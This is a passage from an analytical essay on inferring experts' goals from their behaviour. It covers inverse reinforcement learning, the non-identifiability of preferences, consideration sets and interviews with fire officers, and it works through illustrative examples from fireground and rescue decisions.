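Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, set out a general method in which the observer decides which features of a decision maker to fix in advance and which to infer. Their main example extends the noisy-rational model by giving each action a prior probability p(a), which could come from clinical guidelines. With the notation used so far, the rule is

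P(a) = p(a)·exp(β·r(a)) / Σ p(b)·exp(β·r(b))

The prior could also represent what tends to come to mind. An option with a prior of zero drops out of the comparison. With β at 5, the observer in the earlier example was more than 99 percent sure that the officer preferred the inside attack. If he gives that attack a prior of 0.95, he should be only 90 percent sure, and with a prior of 0.999, only 53 percent. Jarrett and colleagues do not use the prior this way, and in their experiments they give every action the same prior.

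Those experiments show how a flawed procedure can look like an unusual goal. Two simulated doctors order tests until they are ready to make a diagnosis. The penalty for a wrong diagnosis is 3.6 times the reward for a correct one. Both doctors tend to decide after two positive tests, when an unbiased doctor would wait for a third. One overestimates how much the tests reveal, and the other evaluates them correctly but settles for less evidence. Ordinary IRL infers a penalty ratio of about 2.7 for the first doctor and 2.6 for the second, so it underestimates how much both want to avoid misdiagnosis and cannot distinguish between them. The proposed method correctly identified the two biases, but it was given the true rewards and penalties.

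They did the same with real clinicians, using records of 1,737 patients from a study of Alzheimer's disease. The clinicians decided every six months whether to order a brain scan. Jarrett and colleagues specified what a scan costs and what a confident diagnosis is worth, then estimated how optimistic the clinicians were. The clinicians appeared much less optimistic about women, patients over 75 and those with a genetic risk factor.

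This method is useful for finding biases, but it doesn't recover the clinicians' goals, because the researchers supplied them. If clinicians cared more about reaching a firm diagnosis for older patients, that preference could appear in the results as pessimism. The study protocol may also have determined some of the scans. Jarrett and colleagues call their results an "as-if" interpretation, not an account of what happens in a clinician's head. Their method is therefore closer to the noisy-rational defense than it first appears.

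In *Capturing a Commander's decision making style*, Russell, Santos and colleagues (2017) apply IRL to military command. They model a commander's decisions in an online naval warfare game as a series of mental states, with actions that move him from one to the next. They then use IRL to assign each action a reward meant to reflect how close he is to achieving his goal. They use these rewards to compare rational, intuitive and spontaneous decision-making styles, and to recommend actions like those the commander would have taken himself.

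If commanders with the same mission are assigned different rewards because their styles differ, the rewards reflect how they decide as well as what they want. This may not matter for a program that makes recommendations in a commander's own style. But someone who treated the rewards as the commanders' goals could conclude that an intuitive commander and a methodical one were trying to achieve different things.

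### Learning the procedure from data

All these models require someone to guess in advance how the demonstrator decides. Rohin Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn this from data instead, in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. (Rushit Shah, who did the work on acceptable landings, is a different researcher.) They used a neural network to represent the demonstrator's planning procedure, which turns a map and a set of rewards into actions. They could then use the trained network to search for the rewards that best explained new actions.

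They could not learn the procedure and the rewards together without making assumptions, since any behavior fits any rewards under some procedure. They therefore assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way in similar situations, and added one of two further assumptions. In one version, the observer knows the rewards for some of the tasks and learns the procedure from those. In the other, the observer assumes the demonstrator is close to optimal, so starts with a network trained to plan well and then adjusts it.

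The demonstrators were 12 computer programs that moved around small mazes. Six made no random errors: an optimal planner, a short-sighted one, two that were prone to temptation, one that was overconfident about where its moves would lead and one that was underconfident. The other six were the same programs with random errors added. The researchers had 8,000 demonstrations from each program. In the tests where the observer was given some of the rewards, it was given them for 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations. The researchers measured success as the share of the maximum possible reward that a perfect planner would earn if it relied on the inferred rewards.

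| Demonstrator | Assume optimal | Assume noisy-rational | Learn from known rewards | Learn, starting near optimal | Exact planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3% | 73.9% | 86.9% | 88.5% | 98.1% |
| Noisy-rational | 8.5% | 90.7% | 91.4% | 91.3% | 8.7% |
| Short-sighted | 82.8% | 77.0% | 81.0% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Overconfident and noisy | 7.0% | 84.1% | 79.2% | 86.3% | 8.7% |
| Average of all 12 | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% | 71.9% |

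On average, learning the procedure worked better than assuming either optimality or noisy rationality. But Rohin Shah and colleagues conclude that this benefit is "dwarfed" by the loss from using a neural network, which only approximates good planning. They base this on the optimal demonstrator, where an exact planner did about 11 points better than the network that learned from known rewards. However, the exact planner was nearly useless for some of the noisy demonstrators, and did worse on average than either way of learning. Their results support the narrower conclusion that an exact model is best when it happens to be right.

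They also tested how well each method predicted the demonstrators' moves in new mazes with the same rewards but different walls. One network learned the procedure and the rewards together without starting near optimal. It predicted 72 percent of the optimal demonstrator's moves, more than any other method, but its inferred rewards earned less than 3 percent of the maximum. The exact planner predicted only 26 percent of the moves, and its inferred rewards earned 98 percent. Predicting moves is hard in these mazes because several are often equally good. Even so, the results are a serious problem for defending a demonstrator model by its predictions alone, because a network with the wrong rewards can predict well, even in new circumstances, if its planning procedure is wrong in a way that compensates.

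None of the 12 programs satisficed or acted by recognition, and the assumptions may not suit people who do. Rohin Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks, because they rely on rules of thumb specific to each. In the RPD model, such specific knowledge makes someone an expert. Learning from known rewards seems more promising, since instructors can set the goal in a training exercise and observe what officers do. But the programs each provided thousands of demonstrations in simple mazes, while the fire officers interviewed in 1985 described only 32 incidents between them.

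## The view that behavior alone cannot reveal goals

Rohin Shah and colleagues had to add assumptions because they could not use their data alone to separate what the demonstrators wanted from how they planned. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that more data of the same kind would not have helped. If they are right, even an improved model of the demonstrator is still a guess, and an observer who wants to know an expert's goals needs evidence besides the expert's actions.

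### Three commanders who behave identically

Mindermann and Armstrong model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, the procedure that turns R into a policy π. A pair fits the person's behavior if p(R) = π. To make the problem as easy as possible, they assume the observer knows the whole policy. The observer can therefore predict every action and has nothing more to learn by watching.

Any reward function fits any policy, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces the observed policy. This is a serious problem for someone who wants to act on the observed person's behalf. Whatever he does, under some reward function his result falls short of the best one by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

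In a simplified version of the apartment building case, the commander sends hoses to the lower floors if the fire is still in the laundry shaft and orders search and rescue if it has spread. Mindermann and Armstrong's recipe gives three pairs that fit this policy.

| Situation and action | Maximizer's reward | Minimizer's reward | Table follower's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaft fire, send hoses (what he does) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
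| Shaft fire, search and rescue | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spreading fire, send hoses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spreading fire, search and rescue (what he does) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| How he picks an action | Highest reward | Lowest reward | Looks up the situation in a fixed table |

The three commanders act alike at every fire, but a machine built to serve their goals would act differently for each. It would copy the maximizer, since he already gets the highest reward available. For the minimizer, it would send hoses when people needed rescuing. For the table follower, it would have no reason to prefer any action.

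A table follower is the natural model of an expert who only matches patterns. In the simplest case of the recognition-primed decision model, a commander recognizes the kind of fire and does what is typical. If he does nothing more, a table of situations and actions describes him completely, and a reward function adds nothing. Mindermann and Armstrong do not discuss recognition, but a critic of inverse reinforcement learning can use their construction to state precisely how an expert's behavior may contain no goals to find.

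Klein's prototypes do include goals, and a commander who imagines an action to see whether it will work must have some idea of what counts as working. But an observer who only watches the commander cannot see his goals or what he imagines. If the commander keeps his crew off a staircase because he imagined it collapsing, the observer can explain that by adding a row for weak staircases to the table.

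### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. "Save lives, then property" sounds much simpler than a table with a row for every possible fire, so this preference ought to rule out the theory that the expert is following such a table.

Mindermann and Armstrong measure the complexity K of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, nobody has to write out the table row by row. Suppose a short program contains the commander's real planner and real goals. Running it produces his policy. A few more lines can turn that policy into a fixed table and set every reward to zero, so

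K(table, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c

where c is the length of the extra lines. The table follower is therefore at most slightly more complex than the real commander, and the same reasoning applies to the maximizer and the minimizer.

Mindermann and Armstrong also argue, without proving it, that the real pair is more complex than these three, because it has to specify which parts of a person's behavior are errors. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to give the size of this error for each person and explain why it seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. The policy alone does not contain that information. People also disagree about what is irrational, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them.

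Even if this argument fails, we cannot use simplicity to distinguish a person's goals from their opposite. Every pair (p, R) has a counterpart (−p, −R) that produces the same behavior, and in most programming languages it takes no more code to find the lowest number than the highest. A model of a commander who wants to save lives is therefore about as simple as a model of one who wants people to die but always chooses the worst action for achieving that.

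The phrase "about as simple" is the weak point. Under the usual mathematical version of Occam's razor, each extra bit of program halves a hypothesis's probability, so ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. The size of c depends on the programming language, and Mindermann and Armstrong concede that their theorem is false in some languages. But if an observer relied on one of those languages, his conclusion about what the commander wants would depend on his choice of language.

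### Modeling mistakes

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had reached a similar conclusion in a 2015 essay, though he did not prove a theorem. He imagined an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer's task is to find a reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano called this the "easy goal inference problem" because real observers have much less to work with, but he thought that even this problem was wide open.

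Christiano argues that if inferred goals are used only to help a machine match an expert, a more accurate model of the expert is always better, and a perfect one gives a perfect copy. To do better than the expert, the machine must identify and discard the expert's mistakes, so he calls the model of error "the main affair." If two error models predict the same behavior and disagree only about which of it was a mistake, more data cannot show which model is right.

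For example, an officer might always enter by the front door even though the side door would serve her goals better. One observer thinks she prefers the front door, and another thinks she uses it out of habit. Both predict her behavior perfectly, but only the second would build a machine that tries the side door.

Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks, where people act more or less rationally and a simple model of error is roughly right. He thinks inferring goals can work for driving from one place to another but probably not for designing a city or running a company. Commanding at a fire seems to fall in between. Its main goals are few and widely shared, but an observer might still want to learn how much risk to a crew the commander thinks saving a house is worth.

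*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts that methods using only behavior must make strong assumptions about how rewards lead to behavior. It considers learning this relationship from cases where the rewards are known, as Rohin Shah and colleagues did, but the observer must still learn those rewards from something other than behavior.

### Ruling out the wrong commanders

People constantly infer one another's goals, and often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share normative assumptions, not learned from observation, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Nobody at a fire seriously wonders whether the commander is trying to kill the occupants, and an observer can use the same assumptions to rule out the minimizer.

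This is a good reply, and Mindermann and Armstrong accept it, since their theorem shows only that some such assumption is necessary. But it is less useful for choosing between plausible explanations. For example, we cannot tell by common sense whether a commander who keeps his crew inside for a long time cares a great deal about the house, underestimates how soon the floor will fail, or trained in a department that always fought fires from inside.

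*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) suggests the more systematic assumption that people make good use of their limited time and mental effort, which is called resource rationality. This fits the RPD model, in which an experienced commander loses little by acting on his first idea. Mindermann and Armstrong had considered a version in which apparent biases were good solutions to the problems people's ancestors faced. They thought it extremely difficult to apply, and objected that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. That objection is weaker for fire commanders, who learned many of their habits from training and earlier fires.

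Another reply is to watch the expert in more varied circumstances. Suppose a commander sends his crew to trapped people by the stairs at one fire, by a ladder at the next, and over a neighboring roof at a third. An observer would naturally conclude that he wants to rescue people and doesn't care how. This approach works very well if the observer knows that the person acts optimally. According to Mindermann and Armstrong, Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that seeing optimal behavior in every possible environment resolves all the ambiguity except harmless differences of scale.

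Observing the commander at varied fires is not enough to identify his goals unless the observer can already rule out planners that minimize reward. Whenever planner p with reward R predicts the commander's action at a new fire, the minimizing planner −p with reward −R predicts the same action, so no number of fires can distinguish the two. Once the observer has excluded such planners, varied fires can help him find out whether the commander cares about the rescue or about the stairs.

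A third reply is that how an expert acquired his patterns can suggest what his goals are. Suppose two commanders always attack fires from inside, one because he lost several houses by attacking from outside, and the other because his chief reprimanded him for doing so. Their histories suggest different goals, even though their policies are now identical. As *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out, much of the earlier work on modeling people's errors treats a person's policy as fixed, and so cannot use this kind of evidence.

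Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem also covers people who learn, because their framework allows the situation to include everything that has happened so far. An observer interpreting these histories must therefore still assume that people repeat what turned out well by their own standards. This assumption is easier to accept than the assumption that experts choose optimally. The lack of career-long records is the practical obstacle here, as it is for the models that store experience. In jobs where experts rarely see the results of their decisions, their habits may also reveal more about their teachers' goals than about their own.

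### Asking the expert

The researchers who studied fire officers in 1985 took a more direct approach by interviewing them. Klein and colleagues' published interview guide lists questions for each decision, and several cover exactly what Mindermann and Armstrong's observer cannot see.

| What the interviewer asks | What the answer can add to the action |
|---|---|
| What was the objective of the command? | The goal |
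| What information did the officer have, and how confident was he in it? | His beliefs |
| What other options did he consider? | The considered options |
| What rule was he following, and how conscious was he of making a decision? | How he decided |
| If the decision was not the best, what knowledge or training was missing? | Which parts of his behavior were mistakes |

One of the interviews shows how much an expert's answers can change what an observer would infer from behavior. A captain walked around a burning four-story apartment building and knew he would need a second alarm to bring more crews, but he put off calling it. Someone with only the radio log might infer that he had not seen the danger, or did not want to draw on the city's reserves. He waited so that the crews already on their way would have time to set up, and to avoid the confusion of too many arriving at once.

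At the same fire, the captain took a ladder crew off the roof and sent it to search the third floor. This went against his plan, but he did it because a woman kept following him and insisting that somebody was trapped there. An observer who saw only the order might think searching the third floor had been his priority all along.

The critical decision method is a form of cognitive task analysis. According to Global Cognition, analysts pick out the decisions, cues, goals and strategies in transcripts of what experts have said, arrange them in tables or diagrams, and use the results to design training or decision aids. Gary Klein's website also lists a "situation awareness record," which tracks how an expert's goals and use of cues change during a case. An observer could compile his list of prototypes from such records.

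These methods were developed mainly to study what experts know. *Critical decision method for eliciting knowledge* (Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor, 1989) emphasizes questions about the distinctions experts perceive, the cues they rely on and what they regard as typical. The interviews reveal goals incidentally, but seldom show how an expert would trade one goal for another. The 1985 guide has no question about how much danger to a crew would be acceptable to save a house, though an interviewer could add one.

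### What people can say about their goals

The best-known challenge to relying on people's explanations of their own choices is Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 paper. In one study they described, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose those farther to the right. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned the position. An expert who acts on whatever comes to mind first could make the same kind of mistake and sincerely describe a habit as a preference.

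K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in 1980 that people report fairly accurately what they are attending to, but much less reliably what caused their behavior. By this standard, a commander's account of his objective is good evidence if he had the objective in mind at the time, and weaker evidence if he acted automatically and worked out a purpose when the interviewer asked. Klein and colleagues cite a published refutation of Nisbett and Wilson, but still call introspection an indirect measure with its own biases.

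What people say is also behavior, so Mindermann and Armstrong's argument applies to interviews too. A commander could give all the same answers while wanting the opposite. Mindermann and Armstrong add that even the order of the questions can change people's judgments of their own values. Interviews therefore still require an assumption, but they let the observer assume that an expert's account of his aims is roughly true instead of assuming that his actions are nearly optimal. For a commander's immediate objective, the first assumption seems much safer, and the observer can check it against what the commander does at other fires.

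### Matching algorithms to medics

In the Moment is the largest recent effort to measure how individual experts make such decisions. DARPA (2022), the U.S. military's advanced research agency, announced it as a program for difficult decisions with no agreed right answer. The program compares an algorithm's decisions with those of a particular trusted person, whereas researchers usually compare an algorithm's answers with ones that people agree are correct. It began with medical triage, deciding which patients to treat first.

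The researchers describe people by their attributes, such as a tendency to stick to protocol. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) uses six attributes drawn from earlier research and from cognitive task analysis interviews with triage experts. Each possible choice in its 62 scenarios shows a high or low level of some attribute. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), a thief has worse injuries than the person who tried to stop him. A language model with no special instructions treated the thief first. When told to give weight to moral desert, it treated the other patient first.

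Hu and colleagues' best model, a version of Llama 2, made the intended choice about half the time without instructions and about 85 percent of the time with instructions and repeated sampling. This shows that even a small, older model can follow a description of an attribute, but it does not show that the description fits any real medic.

Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, measured attributes in people, including how strongly someone prefers to save the most lives, even if that means passing over the worst injured. Participants answered a series of triage questions, and the researchers turned each person's answers into a probability distribution showing the typical choice and how much it varies. They did the same for algorithms and calculated how similar the distributions were. Participants then saw the decisions of unnamed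 decision makers, without knowing whether these were people or machines, and rated how much they trusted them.

The results were mixed. In a study of 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics, similarity did not significantly predict trust. The researchers suspected that they had asked too few questions, about 12 per attribute, because they had estimated that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 per scenario. In the next study they asked only six per scenario but added scores for the severity of each patient's injuries. Similarity then predicted trust for the attribute of saving the most lives, but not for the priority people gave to patients' later quality of life. It predicted trust for both after the researchers changed their scoring method and reanalyzed the same data, which is weaker evidence than a new study would be.

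McVay, de Visser and colleagues report a clearer result from 64 military medical staff in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. They measured four attributes, including how much people favor patients from their own unit and how much they protect themselves from danger. Participants trusted algorithms more when the algorithms decided as they did, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so similarity accounted for roughly 5 percent of the variation in trust. When participants had to delegate to either a matched or an unmatched algorithm, they chose the matched one 85 percent of the time.

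A medic may well trust an algorithm that shares her mistakes, so neither trust nor delegation shows that the researchers found out what these people want. An attribute such as sticking to protocol describes how someone decides as much as what she is trying to achieve. The finding most relevant to inferring goals is that participants' answers to the written questions also predicted their actions in a virtual reality simulation, such as the order in which they treated patients. McVay and colleagues do not say how accurate these predictions were. In the simulation, participants had to think of actions themselves, whereas the written questions listed the options for them. The program's second phase extends the work to cybersecurity, according to Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026).

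### Combining explanations with actions

Some recent IRL research makes the inferred goals easier to discuss. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write a reward function as computer code, based on an expert's recorded actions. The expert explains nothing, but people can read and check the code. A commander, or someone explaining the code to him, might notice that it rewards speed but not crew safety.

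In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a person first demonstrates a task without guidance. The researchers then direct her attention to features that her demonstrations left unclear, and she demonstrates the task again. Their method assumes that her reward function is the same both times, but gives each set of demonstrations its own rationality coefficients because she was attending to different things.

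Suppose an officer repeatedly chooses between two plans that differ only in their risk to her crew, and that safety is worth w to her. She picks the safer plan in six of her first ten choices, which she makes unprompted, and in nine of the next ten, after someone mentions the risk. An observer who pools all 20 choices and sets β to 1 gets w = ln(15/5), or about 1.1. If he keeps β at 1 for the later choices but allows a lower value for the earlier ones, he gets w = ln(9/1), or about 2.2, and an earlier β of about 0.18. Pooling the choices therefore halves his estimate of how much she cares about safety.

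The higher estimate is right only if the reminder helped her act on what she already wanted. The reminder may instead have made her more cautious than she would want to be at a real fire, and the 20 choices fit both explanations equally well.

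## Which options the expert is assumed to have rejected

Interpreting an action as a choice requires deciding which options the person rejected. The noisy-rational model puts these options in the denominator, and IRL researchers usually include everything the person could have done. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), for example, treats demonstrations as choices from the full set of states and actions. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that assuming complete information about the menu of available choices is a limitation of the models they teach.

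The fire officers interviewed in 1985 can hardly have rejected alternatives they first heard of from an interviewer. In one of their incidents, an officer rejected three options and could explain why, but at the time he didn't think of another option that he later wished he had used.

### The overpass rescue

One winter night, a rescue squad answered a call about a woman threatening to jump from a highway overpass. When they arrived, she was lying semi-conscious above an interstate, face down across the narrow metal bars that held up a road sign. The lieutenant in charge said his main concern was to secure his men before they risked their lives. Two of them climbed out without safety ropes anyway and took hold of her just before she started to slide. The lieutenant sent a ladder truck to the road below to block traffic and raise its ladder.

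He then had to find a way to secure her. The standard equipment was a Kingsley harness, which snaps on quickly from the front. He imagined turning her over to put it on and realized this would endanger her and his men. He also thought of attaching it from behind, but judged that this would strain her back. Next he considered a Howd strap, another standard device, but it also attaches from the front. He tried to think of another way to use the strap and found none simple enough to talk his crew through.

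Then he remembered the ladder belt, which firefighters wear to clip themselves to a ladder. It could go on from behind, it had only one buckle, and a rope could tie it to the men above her. Less than a minute after he arrived, he ordered it brought out.

The belt did not work. While the crew struggled to add a Howd strap to lift her, the woman began to slip off the bar. The men on the ladder said they were ready to catch her, so the lieutenant decided to let her down, guided by the belt. But a ladder belt is made to fit over a firefighter's heavy coat, and she was slender and limp. She slid through it and fell into the arms of the men below.

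Klein and colleagues write that tying the rope around her wrists would have been a better and very simple option. The lieutenant came to the same view, but only afterward. Nobody tried this option, so its superiority is a judgment made in hindsight. His crew used a rope with the belt, but he hadn't thought of using the rope alone.

### What an observer would conclude

An observer watching a film of the rescue would see the rope and could easily add it to the list of options. Suppose he wants to know whether the lieutenant cared most about the woman's safety or about speed, and thinks the two equally likely. The rewards in this example are purely illustrative, and nothing in the interview supplies them. If safety came first, the rope is worth 3 and the belt 2. If speed came first, the belt is worth 2 and the rope 1. The harness, the strap and the adapted strap are worth 0 either way. With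 β at 2, the probability that the lieutenant uses the belt is

Safety first: exp(4) / (exp(6) + exp(4) + 3) ≈ 0.12

Speed first: exp(4) / (exp(4) + exp(2) + 3) ≈ 0.84

The 3 in each denominator comes from the three worthless options, each of which contributes exp(0) = 1. By Bayes' rule, the observer is now about 88 percent sure that the lieutenant put speed first. He bases this on the belief that the lieutenant rejected the rope, which the lieutenant never did.

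Without the rope on the list, the probability of the belt is exp(4) / (exp(4) + 3), or about 0.95, under both hypotheses, so the observer learns nothing and should stay at 50 percent. If he doesn't know whether the lieutenant thought of the rope, he could average the two calculations.

| Chance that the rope came to mind | Belt, if safety first | Belt, if speed first | Observer's confidence in speed |
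|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 0.12 | 0.84 | 88% |
| One in two | 0.53 | 0.89 | 63% |
| One in ten | 0.86 | 0.94 | 52% |
| None | 0.95 | 0.95 | 50% |

The options that the lieutenant did reject are better evidence, although this isn't visible in the example because they have the same value under both hypotheses. He decided against attaching the harness from behind because it would hurt her back. A commander who cared mainly about speed might not have minded, so let the harness also be worth 2 to him. With the four options the lieutenant considered, the probability of the belt is then 0.49 if speed came first and still 0.95 if safety did. The observer should now be 66 percent sure that the lieutenant put her safety first, whereas using the imagined rejection leads to the opposite conclusion.

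### When an extra option does no harm

An observer can sometimes assume that an expert rejected an option he never considered and still infer his preferences correctly. At the house fire, the officer never thought of attacking from the back, but he would have rejected that option if he had. The man at the overpass would have chosen the option he missed, so the same assumption would mislead an observer there.

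*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys the more expensive of two packs of peanuts because its flashy packaging made it the only one she noticed. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

They prove that errors of this kind cancel out on average if two conditions hold. The person must choose the same thing from her own set of options as she would from the set the observer assumes she has. And for any two sets, it must be as likely that she has the first and the observer assumes the second as the reverse. The house fire meets the first condition because the officer would have gone inside anyway, but the overpass doesn't if the lieutenant is right that he would have used the rope.

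Freedman and colleagues also simulated people choosing paths across small grids, where reaching the goal was worth 2 points. They measured how much reward a robot lost by assuming the wrong set of paths that the person had considered. When the robot's set was too large but the person had considered the best path, the robot did very slightly better than with the correct set. When its set was too large and the person had missed the best path, as at the overpass, it lost 0.23 points on average. The largest average loss, 2.06 points, came when the robot's set included a best path that the person had missed and left out paths that she had considered. In that case her choice can be the worst path in the robot's set, and the robot may infer the opposite of what she wants.

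They therefore suggest erring toward a large set of options. This is reasonable when the observer can't find out what the person considered, since a large set at least includes bad options that she avoided. But they drew most of their sets at random. In one further test, the simulated person considered only paths ending at the goal, while the robot also allowed for paths that avoided it, and the robot lost 0.67 points. An expert's omissions are more likely to follow a pattern like this than to be random, so the average results may be too reassuring.

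### Separating preference from attention

Economists have studied the same difficulty in shoppers. Caplin (2016) observes in his review, *Measuring and Modeling Attention*, that standard choice data do not separate what people value from what they perceive. Economists use the term "consideration set" for the options a person pays attention to, and they have worked out when an observer can infer both this set and the person's preferences from her choices.

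Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, assume that a person picks the best option in her consideration set. This alone does not reveal her preferences, because she may have noticed only the option she chose. They also assume that her consideration set stays the same when an option she has not noticed becomes unavailable. So if removing an option she did not choose changes her choice, she must have been considering it, and she therefore prefers her original choice to it.

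For example, suppose an officer uses the front door of a building when the front door, side door and roof are all accessible, but uses the roof when the side door is blocked. This shows that she had considered the side door and preferred the front door to it, but not how she ranks the roof. She may like the roof best but fail to notice it when the side door is open, or like it least but overlook the front door when the side door is blocked.

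The method can correct a serious mistake. Masatlioglu and colleagues describe a shopper who visits only the first aisle of a supermarket. The store puts product x in the second aisle whenever it has product y, so she never buys x when y is in stock. When those are the only two products, she buys y, so she seems to prefer it. With y, x and two other products in stock, she buys one of the others, z. When y sells out, x moves to the first aisle and she buys it instead of z, which shows that she prefers z to y. When z sells out as well, she switches from x to the fourth product, which shows that she prefers x to z, and therefore x to y.

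This is harder to apply to experts because it depends on their choosing inconsistently. Masatlioglu and colleagues point out that if a person's choices fit a single ranking, an observer cannot tell whether she compared every option or noticed only the ones she chose. A satisficing commander with a fixed search order and threshold would make such choices. She meets their condition because removing an option she never reached would not affect her search. But removing one she considered and rejected would not change her choice either, so the observer would learn nothing about what she had considered. They note that her preferences would be fully revealed if she always considered at least two options, but the fireground interviews suggest that commanders usually don't.

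Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, get further by using how often a person makes each choice. In their model, each option a comes to mind with a fixed probability γ(a), and the person takes the best of those that do. The probability that she chooses a is therefore

P(a) = γ(a) × Π (1 − γ(b))

where the product runs over every option b that she prefers to a. She chooses a only if it comes to mind and nothing better does. If nothing comes to mind, she falls back on some default, such as waiting.

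A commander might prefer the rope to the belt but think of the rope in only 10 percent of rescues and of the belt in 80 percent. If these were her only two options, she would use the rope in 10 percent of rescues, the belt in 72 percent and neither in 18 percent. An observer who uses the noisy-rational model with β = 2 would conclude that the belt is worth about one point more to her than the rope.

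If he could also watch her work without certain equipment, he would discover the mistake. Without a rope, she uses the belt 80 percent of the time instead of 72, because she no longer sometimes chooses the rope over it. Without the belt, she still uses the rope only 10 percent of the time, whereas the noisy-rational model predicts 36 percent. In a 2012 version of their paper, Manzini and Mariotti explain that removing a worse option never changes how often a person chooses a better one, while removing a better option makes her choose a worse one more often. He can therefore infer her preferences from these changes, and then use the frequencies to work out how likely each option is to come to mind.

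Their proof that both have a unique answer requires choice frequencies from every possible combination of options. Even for the single comparison in the example, a standard calculation shows that an observer would need to watch more than 400 rescues with a rope available, and as many without, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise from 72 to 80 percent. People are stranded on road signs too rarely for any rescue squad to provide that many cases.

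A more basic problem is that Manzini and Mariotti's model assumes the chance of an option coming to mind does not depend on which others are available. They show that without this assumption, the model fits any data. At the overpass, the lieutenant thought of the belt only after the harness and the strap had failed. A commander who always thinks of the harness first, and finds both it and the belt acceptable, will use the belt only when there is no harness. An observer applying the model would see that she uses the belt more often when the harness is missing and conclude that she prefers the harness, when she may only think of it sooner.

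### What an omission can reveal

Someone who wants to keep the full list of options can reply that training and experience make good actions come to mind and bad ones fade, so an option that never occurs to an expert may be one that she or her teachers rejected long ago. *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research* gives this idea some support. It argues that the options people think of are seldom neutral and may already reflect some evaluation, perhaps through past rewards.

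This reply works well for the house fire, where the officer had sound reasons ready for an option he had not considered, but less well for the overpass. Klein and colleagues explain that firefighters no longer regarded ropes as prime rescue tools, so the lieutenant's omission probably reflects the equipment he was used to more than what he wanted for the woman. Memory also affects choices. *To What Extent Memory Could Contribute to Impaired Food Valuation and Choices* describes experiments in which making options easier or harder to recall changed what people chose when they had no list to choose from.

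The reply also supports a different calculation from the usual one. Suppose the observer starts at 50 percent for each goal and knows that the commander did not think of the rope. He believes that a commander who puts speed first would fail to think of it 90 percent of the time, and one who puts safety first 60 percent of the time. He should then be 60 percent sure that the commander puts speed first, since 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. If he thinks that modern training makes both kinds of commander equally likely to forget ropes, he should stay at 50 percent. Both figures are well below the 88 percent he gets by treating the rope as rejected. The observer can use an omission as evidence about goals only if he knows how goals affect what comes to mind.

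Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model both influences on attention, though for objects on a road instead of possible actions. Their simulated driver tends to notice whatever would improve her plan, but she also has habits, such as ignoring ice. They tried to explain 100 trips by a driver with this habit using IRL, which meant supposing that she enjoyed driving on ice. The best fit was poor. The driver it described sometimes failed to reach her destination, and mostly avoided one of two icy patches that the original driver crossed about equally often.

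Inattention can therefore leave traces that at least some mistaken accounts of a person's goals cannot explain. But Banerjee and colleagues estimated attention only for simulated drivers whose rewards they already knew. They leave it to future work to infer goals and attention together, which is what an observer of real experts would have to do.

### Data that would settle the question

The most direct evidence would be a record of what experts considered. Eye-tracking, one of the methods Masatlioglu and colleagues suggest, suits a shopper looking at a shelf. At the overpass, it would have shown the lieutenant looking at a rope, but not whether he thought of tying it around the woman's wrists. Somebody would have to ask him that, preferably before he knew how the rescue turned out, because almost any alternative would have looked better once the belt had failed.

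Another approach is to show people the options. *Decision makers consider all options in choice triplets* argues that when people choose among three displayed options, all three affect the choice. People can still overlook a feature of an option they are shown. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) allows for this by giving each feature its own rationality coefficient in every question. A coefficient of zero means the person answered as if the feature did not exist. The robot sets these coefficients before it asks, so they are assumptions about the person's attention, not measurements. Answers to such questions can show how an officer would rank the rope and the belt, but not which of them would occur to her on an overpass.

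An experiment could test both. Experienced officers would work through a simulated overpass rescue, with half instructed to put the victim's safety first and half to be quick. Before starting, half of each group would hear a list of possible techniques, including tying a rope around the wrists. The list should be long, so that the officers don't take any one technique as a hint. Immediately after choosing, each officer would say what he had considered.

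Hearing the list should change what officers do if they would use the rope but fail to think of it, and should make little difference if they normally consider the rope and reject it. In the first case, with the invented rewards from the earlier example, officers who put safety first would use the rope about 88 percent of the time after hearing the list and hardly ever without hearing it. The experimenters could also check whether, among officers who did not hear the list, the rope came to mind more often for those told to put safety first. If it did, omissions would carry some information about goals.

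A negative result on that last point would be harder to interpret, because an instruction given minutes earlier may not affect which options an officer thinks of, even if the goals he has pursued for 20 years have strongly shaped them.

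## Whether an expert's goals are fixed or change with the situation

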